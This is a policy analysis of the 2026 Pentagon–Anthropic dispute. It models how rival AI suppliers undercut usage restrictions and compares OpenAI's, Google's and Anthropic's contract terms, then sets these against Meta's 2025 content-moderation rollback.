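Of the eight companies, only xAI, OpenAI and Google could replace Anthropic, and all three had agreed to terms before 1 May. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle took part mainly as cloud companies, which host models. *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a New York Times report republished by the Miami Herald, described the cloud agreements as less important because the model makers' contracts determine how the military uses AI. NVIDIA is chiefly a chip maker. Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released any model by July, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth.

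### A model of undercutting

A simple model can show when a rival's offer is likely to bring down a restriction. The buyer leaves its supplier if

U + P > Q + S

where U is the value of the forbidden uses, including the freedom to decide on them later, and P is what officials gain politically by punishing the supplier. Q is the quality the buyer loses by taking a different model, and S is the cost of switching, such as security testing and retraining staff.

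If the buyer is ready to leave, the supplier still holds out if

C + W + H > B

where C is the goodwill of its other customers, W is the goodwill of its staff, H is the value it places on the harm that its refusal prevents, and B is the business it loses.

The party label affects the buyer's side through P, because officials gain little by punishing a company their supporters have no feelings about. The table compares an unlabelled supplier (U = 45, P = 0) with a labelled one (U = 45, P = 20). All the numbers are assumptions, in millions of dollars a year.

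| Rivals ready to take over | Quality lost (Q) | Switching cost (S) | Q + S | Supplier without a label (U + P = 45) | Labelled supplier (U + P = 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 130 | Buyer stays | Buyer stays |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 80 | Buyer stays | Buyer stays |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 50 | Buyer stays | Buyer leaves |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 40 | Buyer leaves | Buyer leaves |

With these numbers, the label changes the buyer's decision only when there are exactly two rivals. With fewer, the buyer stays even if its officials want to leave. With three, it leaves whatever the supplier's politics. So a buyer's departure is weak evidence of partisanship if good substitutes had just become available, and stronger evidence otherwise.

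The supplier has a real choice only once the buyer can credibly leave. Suppose the contract is worth 100 to the supplier, and refusing the buyer's terms would preserve customer goodwill worth 30 and staff goodwill worth 40. If nobody else will supply the forbidden use, refusing also prevents that use, which the supplier values at 60. Refusing is then worth 130, more than the contract, so the supplier holds out. If two rivals will supply the use, refusing may only change whose model does the work. If the value of prevention therefore falls from 60 to 20, refusing is worth 90, less than the contract, and the supplier gives way.

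This assumes that the supplier cares whether the harm happens. A company that objects only to taking part would not lower H when a rival signs. Amodei seems to have both concerns. He argued that the uses were dangerous, but he also said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded.

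A rival's agreement can also make refusal more valuable, because customers who want a supplier with limits then have fewer to choose from. If that raises C from 30 to 60, the total in the example with two rivals is 120 and the supplier holds out after all. But it gives way if the party label causes penalties to spread to its other business, raising B from 100 to 150. The label may also attract customers who dislike the administration and repel those who support it, so it could raise or lower C.

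### How the model fits the Department's choice

When the Department excluded Anthropic, only xAI had announced a classified agreement, and it was unclear whether xAI's Grok could fully replace Claude. In mid-February, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a defence official who called Anthropic the most "ideological" of the AI developers also admitted that rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. With the assumed numbers, a buyer in that position would have stayed with its supplier.

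There are several possible reasons why the Department did not. A defence official told Axios that it believed OpenAI and Google would both sign, so it may have been counting rivals it expected to sign within weeks. It may also have thought that Anthropic would back down. According to the Miami Herald version of the Times report, officials still hoped in May that the new agreements would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use".

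Timing also matters, and the model leaves it out. Officials gain politically when they announce the punishment, but the buyer loses quality only when it stops using the old AI system. The six-month removal period let the Department punish Anthropic in February and postpone most of the loss of quality. A buyer that can delay removal needs fewer ready substitutes than the table suggests.

Replacing Claude proved difficult. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in bombing Iran despite the ban. In May, intelligence analysts still depended on Anthropic's models, and the move to ChatGPT and Gemini had run into technical problems. The Department was still testing replacements in June, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). Even on the unclassified GenAI.mil, ChatGPT took more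 than six months to arrive. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) dates the agreement to add it to early February, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported its arrival on 31 August, after months of security testing.

The value of the forbidden uses is harder to estimate. The Department says it does not intend to use Claude for domestic surveillance or to pilot autonomous drones. If so, most of U came from its wish to hold every supplier to one standard and avoid contractual guarantees. But officials who want neither use give up little by agreeing to forbid them, so we still need to explain why they would accept such a high switching cost. One possible reason is political. The Times noted that Hegseth had been able to use the fight to criticise Anthropic's leaders as ideological. Another is the value of showing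 other suppliers what happens if they refuse.

Anthropic's next model partly offset the label by giving the buyer more to lose from leaving. If there are two rivals and a new model raises the quality lost by leaving from 20 to 50, the total loss is 80, and the buyer keeps even the labelled supplier. Something like this happened with Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. Martin reports that White House officials pushed for a compromise with Anthropic, and that Trump said in late April that the company was "shaping up". On 1 May, Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but he described Mythos as "a separate national security moment".

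Every company that signs also makes itself easier to replace. Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", Breaking Defense reported. Any buyer might reasonably want several suppliers, but OpenAI will have less leverage the next time the Department objects to one of its limits, because Google and xAI have already signed.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

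A restriction can survive a competitor's agreement if the competitor insists on the same restriction, as OpenAI says it did. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 28 February 2026) lists three "red lines". OpenAI's technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI also published part of the contract, which includes conditions that are not in the red lines.

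The published excerpt begins by letting the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Limits follow, but the Astral Codex Ten guest post interprets the excerpt to mean that they would not automatically override this permission. The post was not written by lawyers, but an expert checked its interpretation of the excerpt.

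The contract forbids using the system to "independently direct" weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing where no rule requires human control. The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Department's own Directive 3000.09, so the buyer largely decides what the clause forbids. The ban on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under the same rules.

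OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. Its head of national security partnerships said the company had meant the law at the time of signing, but the expert consulted for Astral Codex Ten considered that a highly unusual way to read such a contract. The published wording supports OpenAI only in part. It cites the directive by date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing and verifying autonomous systems, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. This became a practical problem in June, when Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive.

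For intelligence work, the contract requires the Department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and with several surveillance laws and orders. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it apparently allows monitoring under some constraint. Another clause bars domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and by other applicable law.

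### Data bought from brokers

The February text left a large gap because it limited only the handling of "private information". Data brokers collect and sell records of where people go, what they buy and which websites they visit. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, explains that buying such records is lawful and that AI analysis of them can amount to mass surveillance.

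If an agency bought a year of location data and purchase records for everyone in a city, a language model could summarize each resident's habits, friends and probable politics, while a human analyst could follow only a few people. No one would have to tap a phone or ask a judge for a warrant. Under the February text, the Department could have argued that this was lawful and that data on open sale was not private.

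OpenAI first answered that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. That did not address the concern, which was about lawful analysis that the Department might not call surveillance. After two days of criticism, Altman asked Michael to rework the text. Under the amendments of 2 March, the Department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban expressly covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reported that night that neither side had formally signed the new language. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflected its red lines.

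The new language closes most of the gap, and on this point the contract now appears stricter than the law. Tracking the city's residents through bought records would be lawful but would breach the contract. But because the ban uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it may not cover Americans' messages that the military picks up while watching foreigners. The agency could also remove the names from its records and argue that they are no longer "identifiable", even if the model could work out who the people are. And the ban begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might use to argue that the ban adds nothing to those laws.

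The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This exclusion is weaker than it seems. Nolan points out that the line between intelligence work and support for military operations has blurred, and that some military bodies do both. An exclusion that depends on the legal category of the work would leave room for similar analysis classified as something else. The ban on tracking matters more because it applies to anyone who uses the system.

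### Who can enforce the limits

OpenAI argues, with some justification, that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Anthropic's two restrictions relied only on the promises of a customer whose use of the model it could not see. OpenAI says that it runs its models in its own cloud deployment, keeps full discretion over its safety software, and can update its classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the Department. If all this works as described, OpenAI could detect and block a breach, whereas Anthropic would probably have learned of one from news reports.

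OpenAI is less convincing when it says that cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons because they need a model running on the device. Astral Codex Ten objected that a model in a data centre could steer a drone over a radio link, as a human pilot does. The link could fail or an enemy could jam it, so relying on the cloud would make such a weapon less reliable, but not impossible. OpenAI's classifiers would have to stop such a use, and the public doesn't know whether they block uses that are lawful but cross a red line.

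The contract papers that The Intercept obtained do not settle this. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet produced their classified agreements. OpenAI's amendment also allows the company's engineers to work at combatant commands, which run military operations. The engineers could watch for misuse there, but their stated job is to help the military use the system.

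The Department also tried to weaken the model's own refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in one of the released documents. OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the Department agreed to remove it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. None of the released documents is marked as a draft. If OpenAI's account is correct, a supplier could still refuse one of the Department's terms and keep the contract. If not, OpenAI's red lines could formally remain in place while the model increasingly did what they were meant to prevent.

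### The terms that each company got

Comparing Anthropic's exclusion with OpenAI's agreement comes close to isolating the effect of the party label, because the buyer was the same and the limits were similar. The Department accepted a limit on bought data from OpenAI three days after it excluded Anthropic in a dispute partly about surveillance. People briefed on the May agreements told the Times that at least some companies had received safeguards similar to those Anthropic wanted. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered anyone terms that he did not offer Anthropic.

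But the wording differed. Anthropic wanted two uses forbidden whatever the law allowed. OpenAI accepted the general permission first and then negotiated exceptions, most of which refer back to the law. A buyer could accept OpenAI's wording and refuse Anthropic's on principle, even if the practical difference was small. An unnamed Pentagon official gave Axios another explanation, that Anthropic would not have a reasonable discussion because of its "personal vendettas". That is consistent with hostility to the company, but not necessarily partisan hostility.

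Competition may explain part of the difference. When OpenAI asked for amendments on 2 March, the Department had just dropped its main supplier and had only xAI besides OpenAI, so it had strong reason to keep OpenAI. Google signed eight weeks later, when the Department already had two other suppliers. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's terms as more permissive than OpenAI's. The model would predict this, although Google may also have asked for less.

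Under Google's contract, as The Information reported it, the Department "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers usually write "shall not" for a binding duty. The oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the contract would allow mass surveillance that a human oversees. Google also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

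| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, as amended | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate tracking, including with bought data | "Should not" happen without human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden where law or Department policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without human oversight |
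| Technical control | Anthropic cannot see or block uses | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over safeguards | Google must adjust safeguards on request |

OpenAI had asked the Department to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. That could have discouraged companies from accepting weaker restrictions, since none would have gained by doing so. Google's agreement suggests that the request did not have this effect, at least for technical safeguards.

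A company can also refuse a particular project and still accept broad terms. Tom's Hardware reports that Google withdrew in February from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review. It then signed the classified agreement in April. Refusing to build a product may prevent more than a clause in a general contract, because a refusal doesn't depend on the customer keeping a promise.

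### What Anthropic's own restrictions allowed

Anthropic's disagreement with the Department was narrower than a comparison of the companies' contracts can suggest. Anthropic had already removed most of its limits for the Department's work. Amodei told CBS that the company accepted 98% to 99% of the military's uses, according to Fortune (2026), though that was presumably a rough impression and not a count.

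The war in Iran showed how narrow Anthropic's restrictions were. On 28 February, the first day of the US campaign, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US forces were choosing targets with the help of Maven Smart System, which used Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and match weapons to them. In June, Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision" (The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026)).

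The Next Web objected that he could not know whether a human had made the decision if he did not know how the military used the model. That is fair, but it applies to only part of what he said. Anthropic can know from its own rules that it allows AI to propose targets for a person to approve, but it can't know whether anyone really considered this target.

The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One officer working around the clock would have had 86 seconds to check each target, while 20 officers sharing the work would have had almost half an hour. Staff may also have reviewed many targets before the war. The pace therefore doesn't prove that human approval was a formality, but it shows how required approval could become one if the number of targets grew and the number of reviewers did not. Axios reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked Congress to require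 at least a few seconds for a human to consider each decision. In a few seconds, a person could stop an obvious mistake but could hardly check whether a building was still a school.

Anthropic, unlike its competitors, refused to let the Department use its model for weapons with no human involved or for mass surveillance of Americans. It did not refuse to take part in war, and replacing Claude with ChatGPT in a targeting system that a human supervises would not remove either restriction. The public has no evidence that the Department has used any rival's model for either purpose.

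### Customers and staff

A company that accepts the buyer's terms can lose business elsewhere. OpenAI faced such strong criticism after its announcement that Altman tried to answer thousands of questions on X. Axios reported that he told employees the company should not have rushed and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amendments followed within three days. The public reaction therefore seems to have led to a limit on bought data in a contract with the Department, which Anthropic's negotiators had not managed to get.

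Anthropic benefited from its refusal, at least for a while. Claude climbed the app-store charts after the break, and the Times reported that the company had won support in Silicon Valley. Chart positions are poor evidence of lasting gains, since they reflect recent downloads, including by people who try an app once and never pay. Anthropic's revenue kept growing that spring, but it was already rising quickly, and nobody can say how much of the increase came from the dispute.

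Staff pressure had less effect at Google. On 27 April, more than 560 employees published an open letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Reports of the signed deal came the next day (The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). Later reports put the number of signatures above 600, many from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. The employees argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its models on classified networks. Management told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military and would continue to do so.

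Fortune (2026) points out that Google could argue in 2026 that competitors had accepted the same language and that refusing could bring legal and business risks. Google had neither argument in 2018, when an employee revolt ended its work on Project Maven. In the model, the competitors' agreements lowered H and the penalties on Anthropic raised B. Those penalties thus helped settle an argument inside Google, which had no comparable party label.

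The contrast with OpenAI may also be due to what the critics wanted. OpenAI could keep its contract and answer many of its critics by adding two sentences to it, while Google's employees wanted the company to give up classified work altogether. Employees and customers may therefore have more influence over the wording of a restriction than over whether the company takes the contract.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

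Some developers address competition in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out what protections they will have in place before they build or release a dangerous model. These frameworks cover a different matter from usage restrictions, but a company faces the same question of whether to keep a costly limit when others have none.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

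The clause has the same logic as the falling value of H. Once someone else has released a dangerous system, one company's restraint prevents less harm. But every developer can use this reasoning, including the one whose release set off the change. If each may drop to just above its least careful competitor, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. Because the company must announce the change, outsiders at least learn that the standard has fallen, which they would not learn from a quiet reinterpretation.

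Anthropic revised its safety policy in the week of Hegseth's deadline, and acknowledged that the earlier version was partly meant to start a "race to the top", in which other developers would adopt stronger safeguards too, Upstox reported. The timing alone doesn't show that the Department's pressure caused the revision, and the company kept its two military restrictions that week. A promise made to get rivals to follow loses part of its purpose if they don't. But a company that refuses a use because it thinks its model is too unreliable still has that reason after its rivals have signed.

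## Comparison: content moderation on social platforms

On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, dropped some of its rules on what users may post and kept others. This comes closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the AI dispute. Every rule belonged to the same company, with the same rivals and the same incoming government, so these factors alone can't explain why Meta dropped one rule and kept another. The government also wasn't buying anything from Meta, so no customer was demanding a use the rules forbade. The rules did differ in whether a political party had attacked them, but they also differed in other ways, above all in whether the law forbade the same content.

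### What Meta changed and what it kept

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the changes in a video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), 13 days before Trump returned to office. Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on "community notes", which users write and rate. It would also drop restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender that Zuckerberg considered "out of touch with mainstream discourse". For example, the rewritten policy allows users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill.

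He also announced that Meta's filters, which had scanned posts for any breach of the rules, would scan only for illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. It would also raise the confidence threshold the filters had to meet before removing content.

Zuckerberg said Meta still took drugs, terrorism and child exploitation very seriously, and its later reports support this for child exploitation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives 1.7 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US national clearinghouse. By the last quarter of the year, the number was 2.6 million, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta also removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025. These counts depend partly on how much abuse and fraud people attempt, but they don't suggest that Meta had stopped looking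 for either.

Meta also kept one rule about false information. Its *Community Notes PAO* (2026) states that the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

### The reasons and the threats

Zuckerberg's reasons were that the filters made too many mistakes, the fact-checkers were "too politically biased", and the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. He admitted that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" as a result. The remark about elections is openly political, but it doesn't show whether Meta was following its users' opinions or trying to please the winner.

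In a book published in September 2024, before he won that year's election, Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would "spend the rest of his life in prison" if he did anything illegal in the election, according to ABC News' *New Trump book defends 2018 Putin meeting, taunts rivals*. Trump's grievance was mainly about money that Zuckerberg had donated to election offices in 2020, so the partisan label applied to Zuckerberg himself as well as to the platform's rules.

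A week after the election, Carr (2024), a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission, made a more precise threat. He wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, accusing them of taking part in a "censorship cartel" with fact-checkers, advertisers and the Biden administration. He reminded them that Section 230, the law that shields platforms from many lawsuits over content, protects only moderation done "in good faith". He then asked which fact-checking services they used in their advertising businesses. The letter does not object to the removal of child abuse, fraud or terrorist material.

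Meta made several friendly gestures toward Trump around the time of the announcement. It donated $1 million to his inauguration and gave his ally Dana White a board seat (Chan, Ortutay and Riccardi, 2025, *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes*). Later that month it agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts (Miller and Madhani, 2025, *Meta will pay $25 million to settle Trump lawsuit*). When a reporter asked Trump whether his threats had caused the new policy, he answered "Probably". He had an obvious reason to claim credit, so his answer adds little to the evidence that the threats themselves provide.

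There is some evidence that Zuckerberg's views had changed earlier. In August 2024, before the presidential election was decided, he told Congress that senior Biden officials had pressed Facebook to censor material about COVID-19, and he promised to resist such demands in future. Facebook had also started fact-checking under pressure, in December 2016, after critics said false news on the platform had misled voters. A company may find it easy to drop a restriction it adopted to satisfy one set of critics when another set gains power.

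Critics attributed the decision entirely to politics. Alexios Mantzarlis, a former director of the International Fact-Checking Network, called it "a choice of politics, not policy". The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, wrote in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and outside its regular procedure. The haste is better evidence of a political motive than the new rules themselves, because a company concerned only about inaccurate filters could have taken its time.

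Supporters could point out they had wanted these changes for years. FIRE, a free-speech group, said they closely matched recommendations it had published in 2024. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed more freedom of expression whatever the motive and noted that Meta's mistakes had included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would loosen its rules evenly, not only on "hot-button U.S. political topics". Inserra (2025) praised the changes in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics* but, as the title suggests, wanted them to rest on something other than politics. Supporters have reason to worry about this too, because a company that loosens its rules when one party wins may tighten them when the other does.

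Giving in did not immediately rid Meta of its partisan label. Republican Representative Jim Jordan called the announcement a "huge step in the right direction", but Republican Senator Mike Lee asked whether anyone could assume Zuckerberg wouldn't return to his "old tricks". Meta's relations with the administration improved over the following months. Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far* reports that Zuckerberg raised the issue of digital services taxes with Trump, who days later threatened tariffs on countries that impose them.

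### Fewer mistakes, mostly from fewer removals

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, excluding those of large-scale spam, may have been mistakes. It halved its US mistakes by the end of March 2025. By August it had cut them by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

This is less of an improvement in accuracy than it seems. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook by mid-2026. About 9% of removals were therefore still wrong, close to the better end of the December 2024 estimate.

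If the share of removals that were wrong fell from 15% to 9%, Meta would make 40% fewer mistakes while removing the same number of posts. To make 75% fewer mistakes, it would also have to remove about 58% fewer posts. This is only an illustration, because the American and worldwide figures cover different posts, but Meta did remove far less. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after.

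Meta also publishes the prevalence of forbidden content, meaning the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled in 18 months, from about one view in 1,500 to one in 500.

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
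| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they label samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta directly blamed its own changes for a further rise between April and June 2025, and said it had since taken steps to limit the damage. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), however, attributes the largest jump largely to how reviewers label samples. If so, people may have been seeing much of this material all along. The new policy therefore caused some of the increase, but nobody outside Meta can say how much.

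Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose less, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025. Meta attributed the increase to a spike in March. The share rose again between July and September, when reviewers' procedures changed.

Prevalence counts only views of content that Meta's current rules prohibit, so it can't measure the effect of dropping a rule. Ynetnews reports that Meta told WIRED the prevalence of hate speech stayed stable throughout 2025. But Meta had narrowed its definition of hate speech in January, so people could have seen more of what the old rules prohibited without the figure rising.

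Outside researchers can avoid this problem by applying one definition throughout. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a frequent critic of Meta, used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of Congress. It compared the six months before the change with the six months after. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported its main finding, that violent threats against lawmakers of both parties had quadrupled.

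Much of that increase came from growth in the number of comments in the sample, which rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million after Meta began recommending political posts again. The change looks different when the counts Ynetnews gives are divided by these totals.

| Type of comment | Count before | Count after | Per million comments, before | Per million comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 818 | 1,357 |
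| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 3,136 | 5,357 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7,136 | 7,125 |

The rate of threats rose by about two-thirds and the rate of hate speech by slightly more, but the rate of harassment didn't change. Lawmakers still received four times as many threats, and the total matters more to them than the rate. The AI models were only about 79% accurate. The second period also began as a new president took office, so some of the increase might have happened under the old rules.

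### Rules that kept their wording and lost some of their effect

No party campaigned to loosen Facebook's rules against gore or threats to members of Congress, and Meta did not repeal them. But these rules seem to have lost some of their effect because Meta weakened the filters that enforced many rules at once.

| Rule | Party label | Did US law forbid the content? | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|---|
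| Fact-checking in the United States | Strong | No | Ended it |
| Limits on speech about immigration and gender | Strong | No | Loosened the rules |
| Violent and graphic content | Little or none | Mostly no | Kept the rule, relaxed enforcement |
| Child exploitation, terrorism, drugs, fraud | Little or none | Largely yes | Kept the rules and the filters |

The fairest comparison is between the rules that no law required. Among these, Meta rewrote or abolished the ones associated with a party and kept the wording of the one that wasn't. Partisan association therefore seems to have affected which rules Meta repealed. It doesn't explain why the filters for child exploitation stayed strong while those for graphic violence weakened, since neither rule was strongly associated with a party. The law and the severity of the harm explain that difference better.

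The label may still have indirectly weakened the unlabelled rules somewhat. Republican politicians had attacked moderation in general as censorship, and Zuckerberg used the same word to justify making the filters less strict. If an AI developer uses one monitoring system to enforce several restrictions, hostility to one could similarly weaken enforcement of the others.

### Why voters divide over removal

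*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) tested three explanations for why partisans disagree about moderation. They may disagree about which posts are true, they may want to protect false stories that help their own party, or they may differ over whether a company should remove false posts at all.

In summer 2021 the researchers showed each of 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false political headlines, one that suited the respondent's party and one that suited the other. They told everyone that fact-checkers had found the headlines false, then asked whether the social media company should remove each headline and whether removal would be censorship.

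Democrats wanted a headline removed 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Republicans called removal censorship 65% of the time, compared with 29% for Democrats. Republicans were equally unwilling to remove headlines that helped their party and those that hurt it. Democrats somewhat favoured their own side, wanting to remove 75% of the headlines that helped Republicans but 64% of those that helped Democrats.

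Although respondents were told that the headlines were false, they still rated about a fifth of them as accurate. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only those who agreed that a headline was inaccurate. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. More accurate fact-checking would not have ended the dispute, because many Republicans opposed removing headlines even when they agreed that they were inaccurate.

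The experiment can't show whether this difference comes from deep values or from party cues. Appel and colleagues suspect that cues play a part, because research from about 15 years earlier had found Democrats more protective of free speech than Republicans. The headlines in the study all attacked politicians, so the result may not apply to health misinformation or hate speech.

*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found more agreement in a survey of 3,357 people about hate speech. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more willing to remove posts, but partisans mostly agreed on which posts most deserved removal. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people. A party label can evidently make opponents seem further apart than they are, and a company that relies on politicians to tell it what voters want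 could also overestimate how much voters disagree.

### Other explanations for Meta's choice

The dropped rules may have been less popular, as Zuckerberg suggested, but surveys offer little support for this. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 people about posts that denied election results, the Holocaust, climate change or the value of vaccines. Most preferred to remove harmful misinformation, although Republicans were less willing. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, majorities chose to remove hate speech against each of the four groups it covered. Neither study tested Meta's rules on immigration or gender, where opinion could differ. The evidence suggests that moderating misinformation was unpopular among Republicans but not among the public as a whole.

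Accuracy is a better argument, since a filter can recognise a known image of child abuse far more reliably than it can judge an insult. This justifies requiring more certainty before removing a post, but not changing what the rules forbid, because a post removed by mistake didn't break them. Meta could have fixed its filters without changing its policy on gender.

Cost seems unlikely to have been the main reason Meta ended fact-checking in the United States. PolitiFact, one of the ten American partners that lost their contracts, reported that Meta kept similar arrangements in about 119 countries. If Meta had simply considered fact-checking poor value, it would presumably have ended it elsewhere too. The foreign programmes may have survived because European law demands more of platforms, or because Meta wanted to try community notes at home first. It has since asked the Oversight Board for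 advice on introducing notes abroad. The Board's opinion, *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*, was favourable provided Meta could guard against manipulation, but warned about repressive regimes.

A competitor's example probably made Meta's decision easier. Elon Musk's X had already cut moderation and adopted community notes, so Meta could copy a working system. But X had also lost advertisers, which gave Meta a reason not to follow. X's example also doesn't explain why Meta announced the changes two weeks before the inauguration, or why it singled out immigration and gender.

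The party label best explains the timing and the choice of rules to rewrite. The complaint about mistakes had merit and could have led to looser filters under a president of either party.

### The advertisers' alliance

Advertisers tried to keep a common standard through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers set up in 2019. Its members agreed on definitions of harmful content, such as terrorism and hate speech, so that each could keep its advertisements away from such material. The definitions also gave platforms a financial reason to moderate.

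In July 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a staff report, *GARM's HARM*, which accused the alliance of coordinating boycotts of conservative media, probably in breach of antitrust law. On 6 August X sued the federation and several advertisers. The federation closed GARM within days, saying that the allegations had drained its resources. The cost of defending a small non-profit was enough to close it before any court had ruled on X's claims. Carr cited the committee's report in his letter to the platforms three months later.

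Partisan framing was only one of the pressures on GARM, because X wanted its advertising revenue back whatever its owner's politics. The alliance was especially vulnerable because its members acted jointly. Antitrust law poses little risk to a company that decides alone not to advertise beside hate speech, but companies that decide together can face a conspiracy claim. AI developers that agreed on common usage restrictions could run a similar risk. After GARM closed, advertisers could still apply the same standards individually.

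### A removal rule that both parties supported

While Meta was loosening its rules, Congress passed a law requiring platforms to remove more content. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate passed it without objection, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

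Republicans evidently don't object to every removal rule. The 48-hour rule protects an identifiable victim, and moderators can apply it without deciding whether a political claim is true. It also binds Meta's competitors, so no platform can win users by refusing to comply. Meta was already acting against some of this material before the rule took effect, removing more than 344,000 advertisements for apps that make fake nude images between November 2025 and January 2026.

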